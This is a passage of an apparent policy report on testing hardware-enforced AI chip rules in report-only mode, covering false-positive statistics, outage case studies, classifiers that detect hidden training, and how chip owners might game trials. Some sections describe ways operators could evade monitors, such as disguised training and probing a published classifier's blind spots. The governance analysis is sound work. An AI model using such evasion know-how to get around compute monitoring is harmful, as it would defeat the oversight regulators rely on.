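If a trial records no false positives in *n* chip-days, the true rate may still be above zero, but its upper bound is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false positives in *n* chip-days is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, more than 95% of such trials would produce at least one false positive.

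For 100,000 chips over 30 days, *n* is 3 million, so the upper bound is about 1 in a million per chip-day. For a job on 10,000 chips, a clean trial therefore can't rule out a 1% chance of a false stop each day, or a 26% chance over 30 days. Getting the upper bound on the 30-day risk below 5% would take about 17.5 million clean chip-days, or nearly six months with the same fleet.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) gives an example with much less data. A monitor of one GPU's electric current raised no false alarms in 28.5 minutes of text generation, but the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate was still 6.3 an hour.

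The rule of three works only if nobody has adjusted the chip rule to fit the same data. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) set the threshold for one of their detection rules so that it added no false alarms on their recordings. They point out that this choice guaranteed the result, and they tested the rule again by setting the threshold on some recordings and checking it on the others. Likewise, if a chip rule's drafters revise it until the old log shows no false alarms, they need new data to calculate the bound.

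### Why a million chips may count as one

The calculation above treats the 3 million chip-days as independent chances for a fault, but many faults aren't independent across chips. Suppose every chip checks its licence with the same certificate, a signed file that is valid for a year. A 30-day trial on 100,000 chips then tests one certificate for 30 days. With *n* at 30, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the daily chance of a certificate fault, and a trial on a million chips would give the same bound.

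If the certificate shared by all the chips expired on day 45, after the trial had ended, the logs would show no failures, and the binding rule would then stop every chip at once. Somebody could prevent this by checking the expiry date, but most shared faults have no date to check in advance.

Other faults affect part of the fleet. If each of 20 data centres has its own clock server, a 30-day trial provides 600 daily observations of clock servers. The upper bound for a clock fault is then about 0.5% per data centre per day, even though the log covers 3 million chip-days.

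Shared causes change how often false positives stop a job, even when the rate per chip is known. At 1 false positive per 100,000 chip-days, a 10,000-chip job would stop on 9.5% of days if faults were independent, but on only 0.001% of days if every fault hit all 10,000 chips together. The rate of such shared faults would be almost impossible to measure, because the fleet might run for centuries between them.

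The failure rate can also change over time. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a cluster of 16,000 GPUs whose failure rate varied sevenfold. A trial run during a month with few failures could make a rule look safer than it is.

### Rare violations among many false events

Even an accurate rule can produce mostly false events if real violations are rare. Suppose a fleet runs 1 million workloads, of which 100 break the rule. If the rule detects 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful work, it produces 99 true events and about 1,000 false ones, so only 9% of events are real violations.

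Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one true event, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would remove 900 false ones, and about half of the remaining events would be true.

For the licence rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% may be realistic, since the chip only has to compare a few facts. Other rules would require software to work out what the chip is doing. For example, a licence might allow inference (running finished models) but not training. Petrie and Aarne expect that software which looks for general patterns in power, memory use or network traffic could flag permitted work or miss violations, depending on how its designers tune it.

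Several researchers measured this in 2026, including Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

| Source | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, using nine of the chip's own readings, such as power and temperature, once a second | 98.2% of 30-second periods classified correctly as training or not; false alarms in 3.06% of periods without training |
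| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from an external current probe on one Nvidia H200 | 97% classified correctly as training, inference or non-AI work |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from an external current probe on one H200 | At least 99.9% of periods with forbidden training flagged; one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work |

These are good results, but a 3.06% false-positive rate is about 30 times the one in the example above and would produce about 30,600 false events from the million workloads. The rate also applies to each 30-second period, so a chip that never trained anything could raise 88 false alarms a day. Rahman and Tajdari also report 100% accuracy on new, undisguised workloads, which is hard to reconcile with the 3.06% rate because none of the permitted work was disguised.

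Kimpson's monitor reduces alarms by raising one only when three of five consecutive periods look suspicious. Even so, one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 270,000 a day across 100,000 chips. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single alarm.

The overall accuracy figures also come from collections where more than half the recordings were of training. If nearly all of a fleet's work were lawful, accuracy would depend almost entirely on the false-positive rate.

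An average can hide a type of work that the software always gets wrong. Kimpson's monitor was trained on recordings of permitted work. When those recordings left out prefill, the stage in which a model processes its prompt, the monitor flagged 100% of prefill. A monitor could also flag a company's new kind of lawful work for the same reason. Rahman and Tajdari's tests used no more than eight GPUs at a time and left out some common work, such as serving many users at once.

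Simpler methods would probably do worse. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100 and found that 101 had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic in the same range as training. Ansari warns that training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as their designs converge. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a method for whole data centres on simulated power data, for lack of real data.

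### Deciding which events are mistakes

Someone has to investigate the 1,099 events in the base-rate example to find the 99 real violations, because the log alone doesn't show which they are. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but doesn't prove a breach. The operator may have made an honest error or had a good reason to depart from the declared work.

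An inquiry is easy when the evidence is a licence date, but much harder when software has mistaken lawful, secret work for training. The owner may refuse to reveal the work, even to clear itself, and may not have a less sensitive job that reproduces the mistake. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model could review the detailed logs on secure hardware at the owner's site, so that no secrets leave the site. That might settle many cases, although the model would also make mistakes.

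Some events will probably remain unresolved. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 violations and 640 false positives, and owners decline to explain the other 399 events. The share of real violations could be anywhere from 5% to 42%. The rule's authors should publish that range rather than ignore the unresolved events or assume that they resemble the rest, since the owners with the most unusual methods may have the most to hide from competitors.

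The resolved events could still help researchers develop better classifiers. Petrie and Aarne say this requires a collection of compliant and non-compliant workloads, and a trial could supply real examples if the workloads' owners agreed.

### Planting violations to find what the rule misses

Would-block events can reveal false positives but not missed violations, because the rule logs no event when it misses one. Checking a random 1% of the allowed jobs will often fail to find missed violations when they are rare. Even if the rule missed half of the 100 violations, the sample would have only about a 40% chance of including any of those 50.

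Planting violations is more efficient. Inspectors could arrange for some chips to run harmless jobs that break the rule, such as an unlicensed job that trains a useless model, and then count how many the rule flags. If it flags all of 300 varied test jobs, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the miss rate for such jobs is below 1%. If it flags 270, it misses about 10%, so 99 confirmed real violations would suggest a true total of about 110.

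The test jobs have to differ, because starting the same unlicensed job 300 times would test only one case. Inspectors should vary the number of chips, the firmware, the type of model and what is wrong with the licence. They should also hide the list of planted jobs from the reviewers, who might otherwise treat those events more carefully than the rest. If the reviewers dismiss a planted violation as a false positive, that is a useful result too.

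These tests would take little computing time for the licence rule, because the check happens at the start of a job and inspectors could then cancel it. Nobody would run a job of 10²⁶ operations just to test a limit, so inspectors could give a test copy of the rule a much lower limit. This wouldn't show whether the count stayed accurate over several months.

Kimpson's experiments show how planted violations can reveal faults that a monitor's log doesn't show. In one, the monitor learned what permitted work looked like from recordings without idle periods, but its alarm threshold was set using recordings that included them. The idle periods looked so unusual that they pushed the threshold above the scores for real training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference and raised no false alarms, so its log would have looked perfect. Testing it on ordinary training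 exposed the fault at once, because the broken monitor flagged only 0.17% of that training, while a working one flagged 100%.

But a monitor can catch an obvious planted violation and still miss a subtler one. Kimpson also added 18 five-second periods of training to the 340 periods of permitted work that set the threshold. The monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, but in one run that hid training alongside inference on the same chip, it missed all of the training. Planted jobs therefore need to include some that closely resemble lawful work, especially if owners might disguise their violations.

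## What do the logs leave out?

A report-only log records a rule's decisions on a fleet where the rule never stopped anything. When a binding rule stops a job, the operator and its software react, which changes later activity on the fleet. The log therefore includes some events that enforcement would have prevented and lacks others that it would have caused.

Suppose the licensed job on 10,000 chips that starts on 1 June has a licence valid until 7 September, but the faulty code reads that date as 9 July. The rule checks the licence at the start and every day after that. In a 90-day trial, the log would contain no would-block events until 10 July. Each chip would then log one a day, for a total of 510,000 by the end of the trial on 29 August. Under a binding rule, the job would stop on 10 July, so at most the first 10,000 of those events could happen.

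### After one wrongful block

With the rule binding, 10 July could go like this:

1. Each guarantee processor reads the licence as expired and halts its chip. A report-only log would show the misread date but no halt.
2. The job loses the work done since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. *PHOENIX* (2026) cites a training system for about 100,000 GPUs that saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, at about 20 seconds a step. At that pace, a halt at a random moment wastes about 17 minutes, or 2,800 chip-hours for this job. The log would show none of this.
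3. The operator's software restarts the job from the checkpoint. Reconnecting the chips is slow, and *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case where it took 1,000 seconds for 2,048 GPUs. The chips then misread the licence again and refuse to link. The log would have no entry for this restart, because in the trial the job never stopped.
4. The software keeps trying. On Lablup's 504-GPU cluster, automatic recovery made 73 attempts over 12 incidents, about six each, and got the job running again in only four of them. With a misread date, every attempt would fail, and the log would show no attempts.
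5. The software treats the chips as faulty and moves the job to others, which run the same rule and also refuse. The log would not show the move.
6. The developer asks for a corrected rule or a new licence, and the chips sit idle. The log would not show how long this took.

Developers are used to jobs stopping. *PHOENIX* cites a system that had a failure about every 18 minutes, each of which stalled the whole job for about 10 minutes. On Lablup's cluster, the median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic recovery and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. Those operators could replace a broken machine themselves, but a corrected rule would need the signatories' approval. If that took two days, the idle time would total 480,000 chip-hours, about 170 times the work lost since the checkpoint.

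Moving the job could also harm other customers, for example by pushing smaller jobs off a second cluster. In October 2026, a power failure in Google's London region sent work to neighbouring zones that still had power. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the sudden demand used up those zones' spare capacity and caused errors there too.

The developer might instead try to continue on 4,900 chips, which the rule allows without a licence. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that saved progress is useful only if the system can restore it on the chips available after the interruption. Some training systems can resume with a different number of GPUs. If the job did resume on 4,900 chips, it would be too small for the rule to flag, so the would-block events logged during the rest of the trial would not correspond to actual blocks under a binding rule.

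Repeated requests might also overload the service that supplies licences. One job probably wouldn't overload it, since 10,000 chips each retrying every 11 minutes would send only about 15 requests a second. The risk is greater when a whole fleet needs renewals at once.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had this problem in October 2025. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a program that holds a lease on every physical server and checks each one every few minutes. A database failed, and the leases began to time out. Customers' existing virtual machines kept running, but new ones wouldn't start. When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the program tried to renew the leases across the fleet. It had so many to renew that they timed out before it could finish, which added more work to the queue.

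AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and the last leases were back at 5:28 a.m., three hours after the database recovered. A report-only licence rule might never produce such a rush, because a chip that keeps working has no urgent need to request a licence again.

### Real blocks and brief slowdowns

The most direct way to find these effects is to make the rule binding for a few volunteer operators. Inspectors could deliberately issue a licence that the rule would misread, leave the operator to deal with the block, and record the retries, requests for help and hours lost. If the volunteers had small clusters, inspectors could lower the rule's 5,000-chip threshold for them.

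But a small cluster may not behave like a large one. Lablup describes a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 machines but not in tests with two to four, and five organisations had to share their monitoring data to diagnose it. Volunteers may also choose a quiet week and a job whose loss would do little harm, which would make a block look less disruptive than it usually is.

A brief slowdown would disrupt work less than a halt, so more operators might accept it. The guarantee processor could slow the chips for five minutes whenever the rule would have blocked a job. Like a Gatekeeper warning, this would reach the people affected and show whether they knew whom to contact.

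But slowing even one machine can delay a whole training job. Lablup cites measurements from clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, where slow machines affected 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed them by 35% on average. An operator could easily mistake a deliberate slowdown for one of these faults. Lablup's staff noticed slow machines only by comparing speeds between sessions. A slowdown also wouldn't show whether a halted job could restart.

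### A stopping mechanism that nobody has used

A report-only trial never uses the parts of the chip that withhold keys or halt work. When the rule becomes binding, those parts might stop the wrong chips, fail to stop a job that breaks the rule, or fail to release a chip after its licence is renewed.

Faulty code caused a worldwide Google outage on 12 June 2025. The code was part of a new check in Service Control, a system that enforces quotas (limits on how much of a resource each customer or service may use). Engineers released the check region by region without trouble, but the faulty part "was never exercised during this rollout" because only a certain kind of policy change would make it run, according to Google's incident report (quoted in Willison, 2025).

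Such a change then arrived with some fields left blank by mistake. It spread worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. Gmail, Google Docs and other services had problems for about five hours, according to Google (2025). In one region, engineers had to limit how quickly the system restarted, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, according to Google's report as posted by Ventrata (2025). According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google said it would have caught the fault in staging if it had put the new code behind a setting for turning features on gradually.

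Even a mechanism that has worked many times can fail in a new situation. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers had used the killswitch behind its December outage several times before. The outage came when they first applied it to a rule that runs another set of rules. A chip's halt might likewise work at the start of a job but fail in the middle of one.

Engineers could look for such faults by causing failures on purpose, a method called fault injection. On a test cluster, they would load an expired licence and check that every chip stopped, then install a valid one and check that the job resumed from its checkpoint. They should try this at the start of a job, halfway through, and during a checkpoint save.

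A system that passes a test may still fail under different conditions. At Google's London site, a test of the backup generators on 14 October 2026 revealed problems, and staff then temporarily disconnected one of the two main power feeds for repairs. Six days later, the other feed failed. The control system still detected voltage on the disconnected feed, so it didn't start the generators, and the batteries ran out within minutes.

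### When the check gives no answer

In a well-isolated trial, jobs don't wait for the new rule, so a check that takes ten minutes or never finishes does no visible harm. If the binding version fails closed, a check that returns no result will stop the job.

Suppose the licence service goes down for two hours during a 30-day trial. The log contains no would-block events for those hours, but the binding version would have stopped every job whose daily check was due. If the rule will fail closed, reviewers should count each missing answer as a would-block event.

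Engineers could simulate an outage during the trial rather than wait for a real one. They could disconnect the licence service from the new rule for an hour and count the chips that got no answer, without stopping any jobs. This would still miss the rush of renewals after the service returned, which is what prolonged AWS's problems.

Engineers need a separate test for how the rule handles wrong data. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an internal account system if that system's responses failed. During the October outage, the account system instead returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate users. For nearly three hours, customers couldn't open a support case about the outage. Engineers could test for this kind of failure by sending the trial rule garbled or outdated licences, though they can only try the kinds of bad data they think of.

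### The grace period before Google's 2020 outage

On 14 December 2020, Gmail, YouTube, Google Calendar and other Google services failed for 47 minutes. The fault behind the outage dated from October, but a grace period had delayed its effect.

SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* quotes Google's incident report on the outage, which began in the User ID Service. This service keeps an identifier for every Google account and handles the credentials that keep people logged in. In October, Google registered it with a new quota system, but parts of the old system stayed in place and wrongly reported the service's usage as zero. Nothing happened at first because Google had a grace period on enforcing quotas. When the grace period expired, automated systems cut the service's quota.

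The cut stopped the account database from saving changes. For security reasons, the User ID Service rejects requests when it detects outdated data, so Google could no longer confirm who its users were. Google's safety checks against unintended quota changes didn't cover a service with no reported load.

The wrong figure, zero, had been in the system for at least six weeks, and anybody who compared it with the service's real traffic would have seen that it was impossible. But a grace period only postpones enforcement and doesn't by itself produce would-block events or assign anyone to read them. Logging the planned cut would have helped only if somebody had read the entry, recognised the mistake and corrected it before the deadline. The same would be true of a chip rule that became binding automatically on a set date.

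Google could at least switch off enforcement quickly. GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020), an incident record from a software company that relies on Google's cloud, includes Google's timeline. Google cut the quota at 11:43 UTC and found the cause at 12:08. It switched off quota enforcement in one data centre at 12:22 and in all of them at 12:27, 19 minutes after finding the cause. Error rates were normal by 12:33. *k* signatories would probably need much longer to switch off a chip rule.

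The record also describes side effects that a log of quota decisions would not have shown. GitLab's staff couldn't open a support ticket with Google because the ticket system depended on the login service that had failed. Some file uploads stayed stuck after the outage because Google's error code signaled customers' software to retry, but the retries could never finish.

A trial's organisers could check whether anyone is reading its log by planting an absurd entry, such as a job with zero chips, and timing how long it takes somebody to report it. They would have to repeat this, since reviewers who are alert in the first week may have stopped looking by the tenth. Reviewers who catch an impossible number might also still overlook a wrong but plausible date.

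### Jobs and dates outside the trial

A trial that ran only in June would end before the faulty code treated the licence, which expires on 7 September, as already expired. The log would show no error, but the binding rule would still stop the job on 10 July.

A short trial could also miss a leap day, a developer's largest training run of the year, or the restart of a whole data centre after a power failure. Engineers can test future dates by setting the clocks on a small cluster forward and running the licence check for each day of the next two years. They would need a test copy of the licence service with the same clock, since the real one would use today's date. They could also run small versions of rare jobs, but these might miss problems that appear only at full scale, as Lablup's early storage tests did.

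Chips and software also change after a trial. When Nvidia's B200 chips were new, developers using the cluster that Lablup describes had persistent compatibility problems, partly because one of their tools didn't support the latest version of Nvidia's software. A rule tested on older chips could have similar problems on newer ones.

New training methods could also make a sound rule give wrong results. *PHOENIX* proposes a system that swaps a failed machine for a spare without restarting the whole job. Suppose the licence rule counts every chip that has ever joined a job, which works well as long as each restart begins a new count. With swapping, each spare would add its chips to the total, even if the job never used more than 4,900 at once. At the rate of hardware failures in Meta's Llama 3 run, with eight chips in each spare, the total would pass 5,000 in about a week, and the rule would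 require a licence.

Rule-makers could catch some of these problems by switching the rule back to report-only mode on the first machines to receive new firmware or training software, and keeping it binding elsewhere. The owners of those machines could break the rule during the test without being stopped, so the rule-makers would want to keep the test short. A short test could miss rare jobs.

### Rules that have no useful report-only form

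Some rules change how a job runs instead of allowing or refusing it. For example, a rule might make an AI chip restart and clear its memory before each job. In report-only mode, the chip could record that it would have restarted, but not whether the restart would have worked or how long it would have taken.

A limit on data transfer has a similar problem. Suppose a job computes for 50 seconds, sends 600 GB to another cluster in 10 seconds, and repeats this every minute. A new rule would limit the transfer to 10 GB a second. The report-only log would show that the job sent data at six times the limit, but the effect of a binding limit would depend on how the developer had written the job. The transfer would take 60 seconds under the limit. Each cycle would then take 110 seconds instead of 60 if the chips had to wait for the transfer to finish, but it would still take 60 if they could compute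 during the transfer.

Applying the limit for an hour on a volunteer's cluster would show which of these happened for that job. The result might be the opposite for another developer's job, or for the same job after the volunteer rewrites it.

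## Will chip owners behave normally during the trial?

An AI developer may not behave normally during a trial on its chips, because it knows about the trial from installing the update and may care a great deal about the outcome. If the rule would cost it money, it might want the trial to go badly. If it expects the rule to become binding anyway, it might use the trial to learn exactly what the rule detects while the rule can't stop anything. By contrast, a website operator that tests its own content policy gains nothing by distorting the results, and most visitors don't know about the test.

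### Four ways to respond

In the earlier example of a 30-day trial, the licence rule wrongly flagged four of 39 licensed jobs and correctly flagged one unlicensed job. Those figures assumed that owners ran the jobs they would have run anyway. Other responses could change the results, as in these invented cases:

| What owners do | Licensed jobs in the log | Wrongly flagged | Unlicensed jobs flagged |
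|---|---|---|---|
| Use their chips as usual | 39 | 4 (10%) | 1 |
| Comply early | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 0 |
| Move sensitive work elsewhere | 29 | 2 (7%) | 0 |
| Produce false positives | 45 | 10 (22%) | 1 |

Owners who comply early might renew their licences long before they expire. If a licence now runs until 4 November of the following year, the faulty code reads the date as 11 April of that year and still accepts it. Three false positives disappear, and the rule looks nearly ready. If owners later go back to renewing at the last minute, the false positives will return, and a binding rule will stop their jobs. But if the new habits last, the trial fairly represents how owners will behave under a binding rule, since that would also make them more careful.

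In the third case, owners move the unlicensed job and ten sensitive licensed ones to chips outside the trial. The false-positive rate changes only a little, but the rule-makers may wrongly conclude that nobody breaks the rule. The ten licensed jobs are legal, but their owners may want to keep details of a secret training method out of somebody else's log.

In the last case, an opponent of the rule runs six extra lawful jobs because it knows the rule will misjudge them. Abandoning the rule would give the opponent what it wants, and loosening it until all six jobs pass might let some forbidden work through. Reviewers should still fix the fault these jobs reveal, but they shouldn't expect a 22% error rate in normal use. Running the rule over logs from before the trial was announced would give an error rate that owners had no reason to influence.

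### Owners who mind being caught

Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who will cheat only if they think nobody will find out, from overt adversaries, who don't mind being caught. They class domestically regulated companies as covert. A company that fears whistleblowers can involve only a few trusted employees in cheating, although dozens took part when Volkswagen modified its cars to pass emissions tests. A state that wants others to believe it is keeping a treaty is also covert, but it might assign hundreds of specialists to cheating. A state that breaks the treaty openly could use thousands.

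The distinction between overt and covert adversaries matters most for rules that use software to recognise types of work. An overt adversary can keep changing its forbidden work until the software accepts it, but a covert one risks being exposed by a failed attempt, and even a successful one may be discovered later. Petrie and Aarne therefore think that rechecking old logs with an updated classifier might deter covert adversaries.

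This deterrent is weaker in report-only mode. Breaking the rule isn't yet a violation, so a normally cautious company can experiment freely. If it also sees each would-block event immediately, it learns the result of every attempt. Owners do need to see the events eventually to explain false positives, but sending them once a month would slow down the experiments and still leave time for corrections in a 90-day trial.

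Rule-makers could also require owners to state truthfully what they ran, and punish false statements but not would-block events. A covert adversary would then have a reason to fear a later check of the logs. The full records would have to be kept until that check, so the chips couldn't overwrite them after a week. An overt adversary would probably ignore the requirement.

### Should the rule be public?

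FlexHEG's designers want an open system that outsiders can inspect for backdoors. Aarne and Petrie note speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A rival state might suspect that a chip had been deliberately weakened too, so Aarne and Petrie propose an international review in which the designers justify each choice.

However, publishing a classifier lets owners look for its blind spots in private, where no log records their attempts. Gargiulo and Kulp tested theirs against four kinds of disguised training, each time leaving that kind out of the classifier's training examples. It caught at least 99% of three kinds but only 48–88% of the fourth, depending on the model. A second check raised that to at least 98%, but owners could look for its blind spots too if it were public. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, which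 might discourage some owners.

Secrecy may not last either. Petrie and Aarne expect that a classifier would be hard to keep secret from a state, and say secrecy would be unworkable for agreements that depend on openness.

The licence rule can be public, because knowing how the chip checks a signature doesn't help anyone forge one. A limit of 10²⁶ operations can also be public if the interlocks count the operations reliably. Checks that repeat a random sample of a developer's declared calculations can be public too, because knowing the method doesn't tell the developer which calculations the chip will repeat.

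Once the limit is published, some owners will keep their computing jobs at 5,000 chips to avoid needing a licence. Rule-makers would have to accept this or limit something harder to divide up, such as the total computation used to build a model.

Rules that infer the type of work from power or memory use are the hardest to publish safely. Kimpson's monitor may do better than most because it compares a chip's electrical current with recordings of the work its owner has declared. To go undetected, forbidden work would have to resemble the declared work, which is harder than just not resembling training. But Kimpson didn't test the monitor against an operator who adjusted its work to evade it.

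Dalrymple's talk on what the hardware should guarantee, *flexHEG* (2025), suggests a compromise. Authorities would have to disclose their policies and could have no secret way to shut down a chip, but the policies could include confidential data for evaluations. In a trial, the rule-makers could publish the rule and keep only the list of planted violations secret. They could publish a hash of the list at the start and the list itself at the end, so owners could confirm nobody had changed it.

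This works less well for a secret classifier. If the rule-makers reveal it after the trial, it won't be secret when the rule becomes binding. If they keep it secret, they are asking rival states to let their chips be stopped by code those states have never read.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

Air pollution research provides good evidence that people adjust to a monitoring schedule. US counties must keep airborne particles below national limits. To save money, many monitoring sites sampled the air only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency published the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

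Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when the county's average for the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. There was no gap near monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared when a monitor that ran one day in six closed. At sites that took samples one day in three, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant.

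Local governments may have helped create the gap. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy. Large gaps were more common in counties with many makers of wood products, whose factories run at about 60% of capacity and can probably reschedule work easily. Power plants often run around the clock and have less room to adjust.

The 1.6% figure is a poor guide to how large the effect would be for chips. A county's air depends on thousands of drivers and factories, while a single company may choose every job that runs on its chips and be able to move one within hours, so a determined owner could distort a trial much more. But idle chips are expensive, and a company that keeps all of its chips busy may have as little room to adjust as a power plant.

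The counties also faced real penalties, including tougher rules for factories and the loss of federal highway money. Zou found no gap around more than 800 monitors for pollutants that had no legal limit. Chip owners might likewise behave more normally if the trial's results couldn't lead to penalties. But they would still have a reason to influence the results if these decided whether a costly rule became binding.

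### Random dates and full coverage

A random start date would do little to make chip owners behave normally during a trial, because they have to install the update and can read its rules. Inspectors could instead keep owners from knowing which days will be examined. For example, they could wait until the trial ends and then pick a random one-sixth of the days for a full review. If an owner ran forbidden work on ten days, the chance that inspectors would examine none of them is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. For 20 days, it is under 3%.

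Zou doubts that a random schedule made at the start of the year would stay hidden from local polluters. Picking the days at random afterwards avoids this problem, but it doesn't help if an owner behaves unusually well for the whole trial. A longer trial would make that behavior more expensive to keep up, but it would also delay the rule.

If the trial covers every accelerator an owner has, the owner can't move sensitive work to one that isn't covered. Full coverage conflicts with the advice to install a new rule on a few machines first, but the rule-makers could install the rule gradually and count only the results collected after it reaches the whole fleet.

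For years, many owners would also have older accelerators with no guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie propose a register of data centres and AI chips, including those without flexHEG, but expect that small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably remain. The register would list an owner's older clusters, but not what ran on them. If use of the newer chips fell sharply when the trial began, reviewers could at least ask whether work had moved to the older ones.

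### Logs that owners can't edit

When Chinese cities switched to automatic air monitors, reported levels of PM10, a type of particle pollution, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher, according to *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022). *Replication* (Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney, 2024) reproduced the result and found no matching jump in satellite data for the full sample. The air hadn't suddenly become dirtier, so the earlier reports had probably been too low. This is a good argument for chip logs that owners can't edit.

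But a secure log can still contain misleading data. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes how Chinese officials lowered the readings of automatic monitors by spraying water near the sensors. In 2016 the central government handed the monitoring stations to six outside firms. Cities then gave more of their other contracts to the firms that ran their monitors. The chance that a city had given its monitoring firm such a contract rose 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5%.

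After these contracts, reported pollution fell but satellite readings didn't. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in the cities concerned, collusion undid 65–130% of any improvement from the reform. So the people who review chip logs should not take other work from the companies they check. This might be hard to arrange if few firms had the expertise. Fisman and colleagues speculate that a similar ban in China might have put firms off bidding for the monitoring work.

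An owner could also create gaps in the log. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) found that a monitor in Jersey City took samples 33% less often on days with a pollution alert. The paper tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 US metropolitan areas. Chip owners could do the same if they were allowed to turn off a trial rule without permission, as the earlier design allows for safety. The log would record each time the rule was turned off, and reviewers could check whether this tended to coincide with large jobs, but they still wouldn't know whether those jobs broke the rule.

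### Comparing the log with power and network records

Satellites were useful in these studies because local officials didn't control them. A chip trial could use power readings similarly. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an owner could fake the readings its own software reports, so they propose a probe that belongs to the auditor. The probe requires physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. Inspectors could attach probes to a random sample of chips, but they would learn little about the rest. Measuring a whole data centre's power would be simpler, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* supports this approach with only simulated data.

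Inspectors may also need recordings of normal work for comparison, but Kimpson warns that an owner could spoil them by running forbidden training during the recording. Inspectors could record the permitted work on their own chips instead, but the results might not carry over to the owner's chips.

Network records can expose some false claims about how an owner uses its chips. Petrie and Aarne imagine a developer that says it uses 20% of a data centre for training and the rest to run finished models, but actually uses the whole site to train one model. A cloud provider might notice this from the connections between the chips, but those connections wouldn't show whether today's job continues one from last month.

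Power and network records cannot show what happens to work that leaves the site. If power use and network traffic both fall when the trial begins, reviewers will know that some work has stopped or moved, but they will have to ask the owner which.

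## When should a rule become binding, and who should decide?

Rule-makers can end a trial too early, so that a faulty rule stops lawful work, as Google's quota system did in 2020. They can also leave a rule in trial indefinitely, where even a sound one prevents nothing, however good its logs are. More than half of the websites that tested a content policy ended up enforcing none. Email has the same problem on a much larger scale, but it also offers a comparison because the US government gave its own agencies a deadline.

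### Half a million domains that only monitor

Anybody can put somebody else's address in the "From" line of an email. DMARC, a standard for catching such forgeries, lets the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) tell receiving mail servers what to do with suspicious messages. The server checks whether a message came from a machine on the owner's list and whether it carries the owner's digital signature. If the message passes neither check, the server looks up the owner's policy. Under `p=reject` it refuses the message, under `p=quarantine` it puts it in the junk folder, and under `p=none` it delivers it as usual.

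The owner can also ask for reports, usually daily summaries of which machines sent mail in the domain's name and which messages failed. With reports, `p=none` is a report-only mode. Suppose a company forgets to list the firm that emails its payslips. Under `p=none`, the payslips still arrive and the failures appear in the reports, while under `p=reject` the payslips never arrive. For this reason, *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with `p=none` and reports, then moving to `p=reject`.

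Most domain owners who publish a DMARC policy still only monitor. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026), from a company that sells DMARC services, found valid policies on 937,931 of the 1.8 million most visited domains, and 525,996 of them (56%) were at `p=none`, the monitoring-only setting. The share was 55% in 2023, and the number of such domains has grown by about 80% since then. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (2026) found a similar result in July, with 46.9% of 458,467 domains fully enforcing a policy, down slightly from a month earlier. The share that only monitors is lower among the most popular sites, at 36% of those using DMARC in Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*.

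Many of these owners aren't running a real trial. The most common record in Berezin's data, found on 58,064 domains, is just `p=none` with no address for reports. Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to publish a DMARC policy since 2024, and Microsoft joined them in 2025, but all three accept `p=none`. Berezin thinks a large part of the internet met these requirements and did nothing more.

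Incentives probably matter too. A domain's owner soon hears about it if `p=reject` blocks a payslip, but a forged invoice usually harms somebody else. Reading the reports also takes time. One man who runs his family's mail servers commented under Berezin's article that he had considered `p=quarantine`, but feared it would worsen his delivery problems and had no time to process the reports.

Owners who did tighten their policies often had little evidence that doing so was safe. *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024), from the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, looked at domains that had moved from `p=none` to `p=reject` since 2022. In 2022, 70% of them had no address for receiving reports.

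### The deadline for US federal agencies

In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01, which applied to most civilian federal agencies. CISA's *BOD 18-01*, the version on the website of the government's cybersecurity agency, gives these dates for email:

| Date | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2017 | DHS issues the directive |
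| 16 November 2017 | Give DHS a plan |
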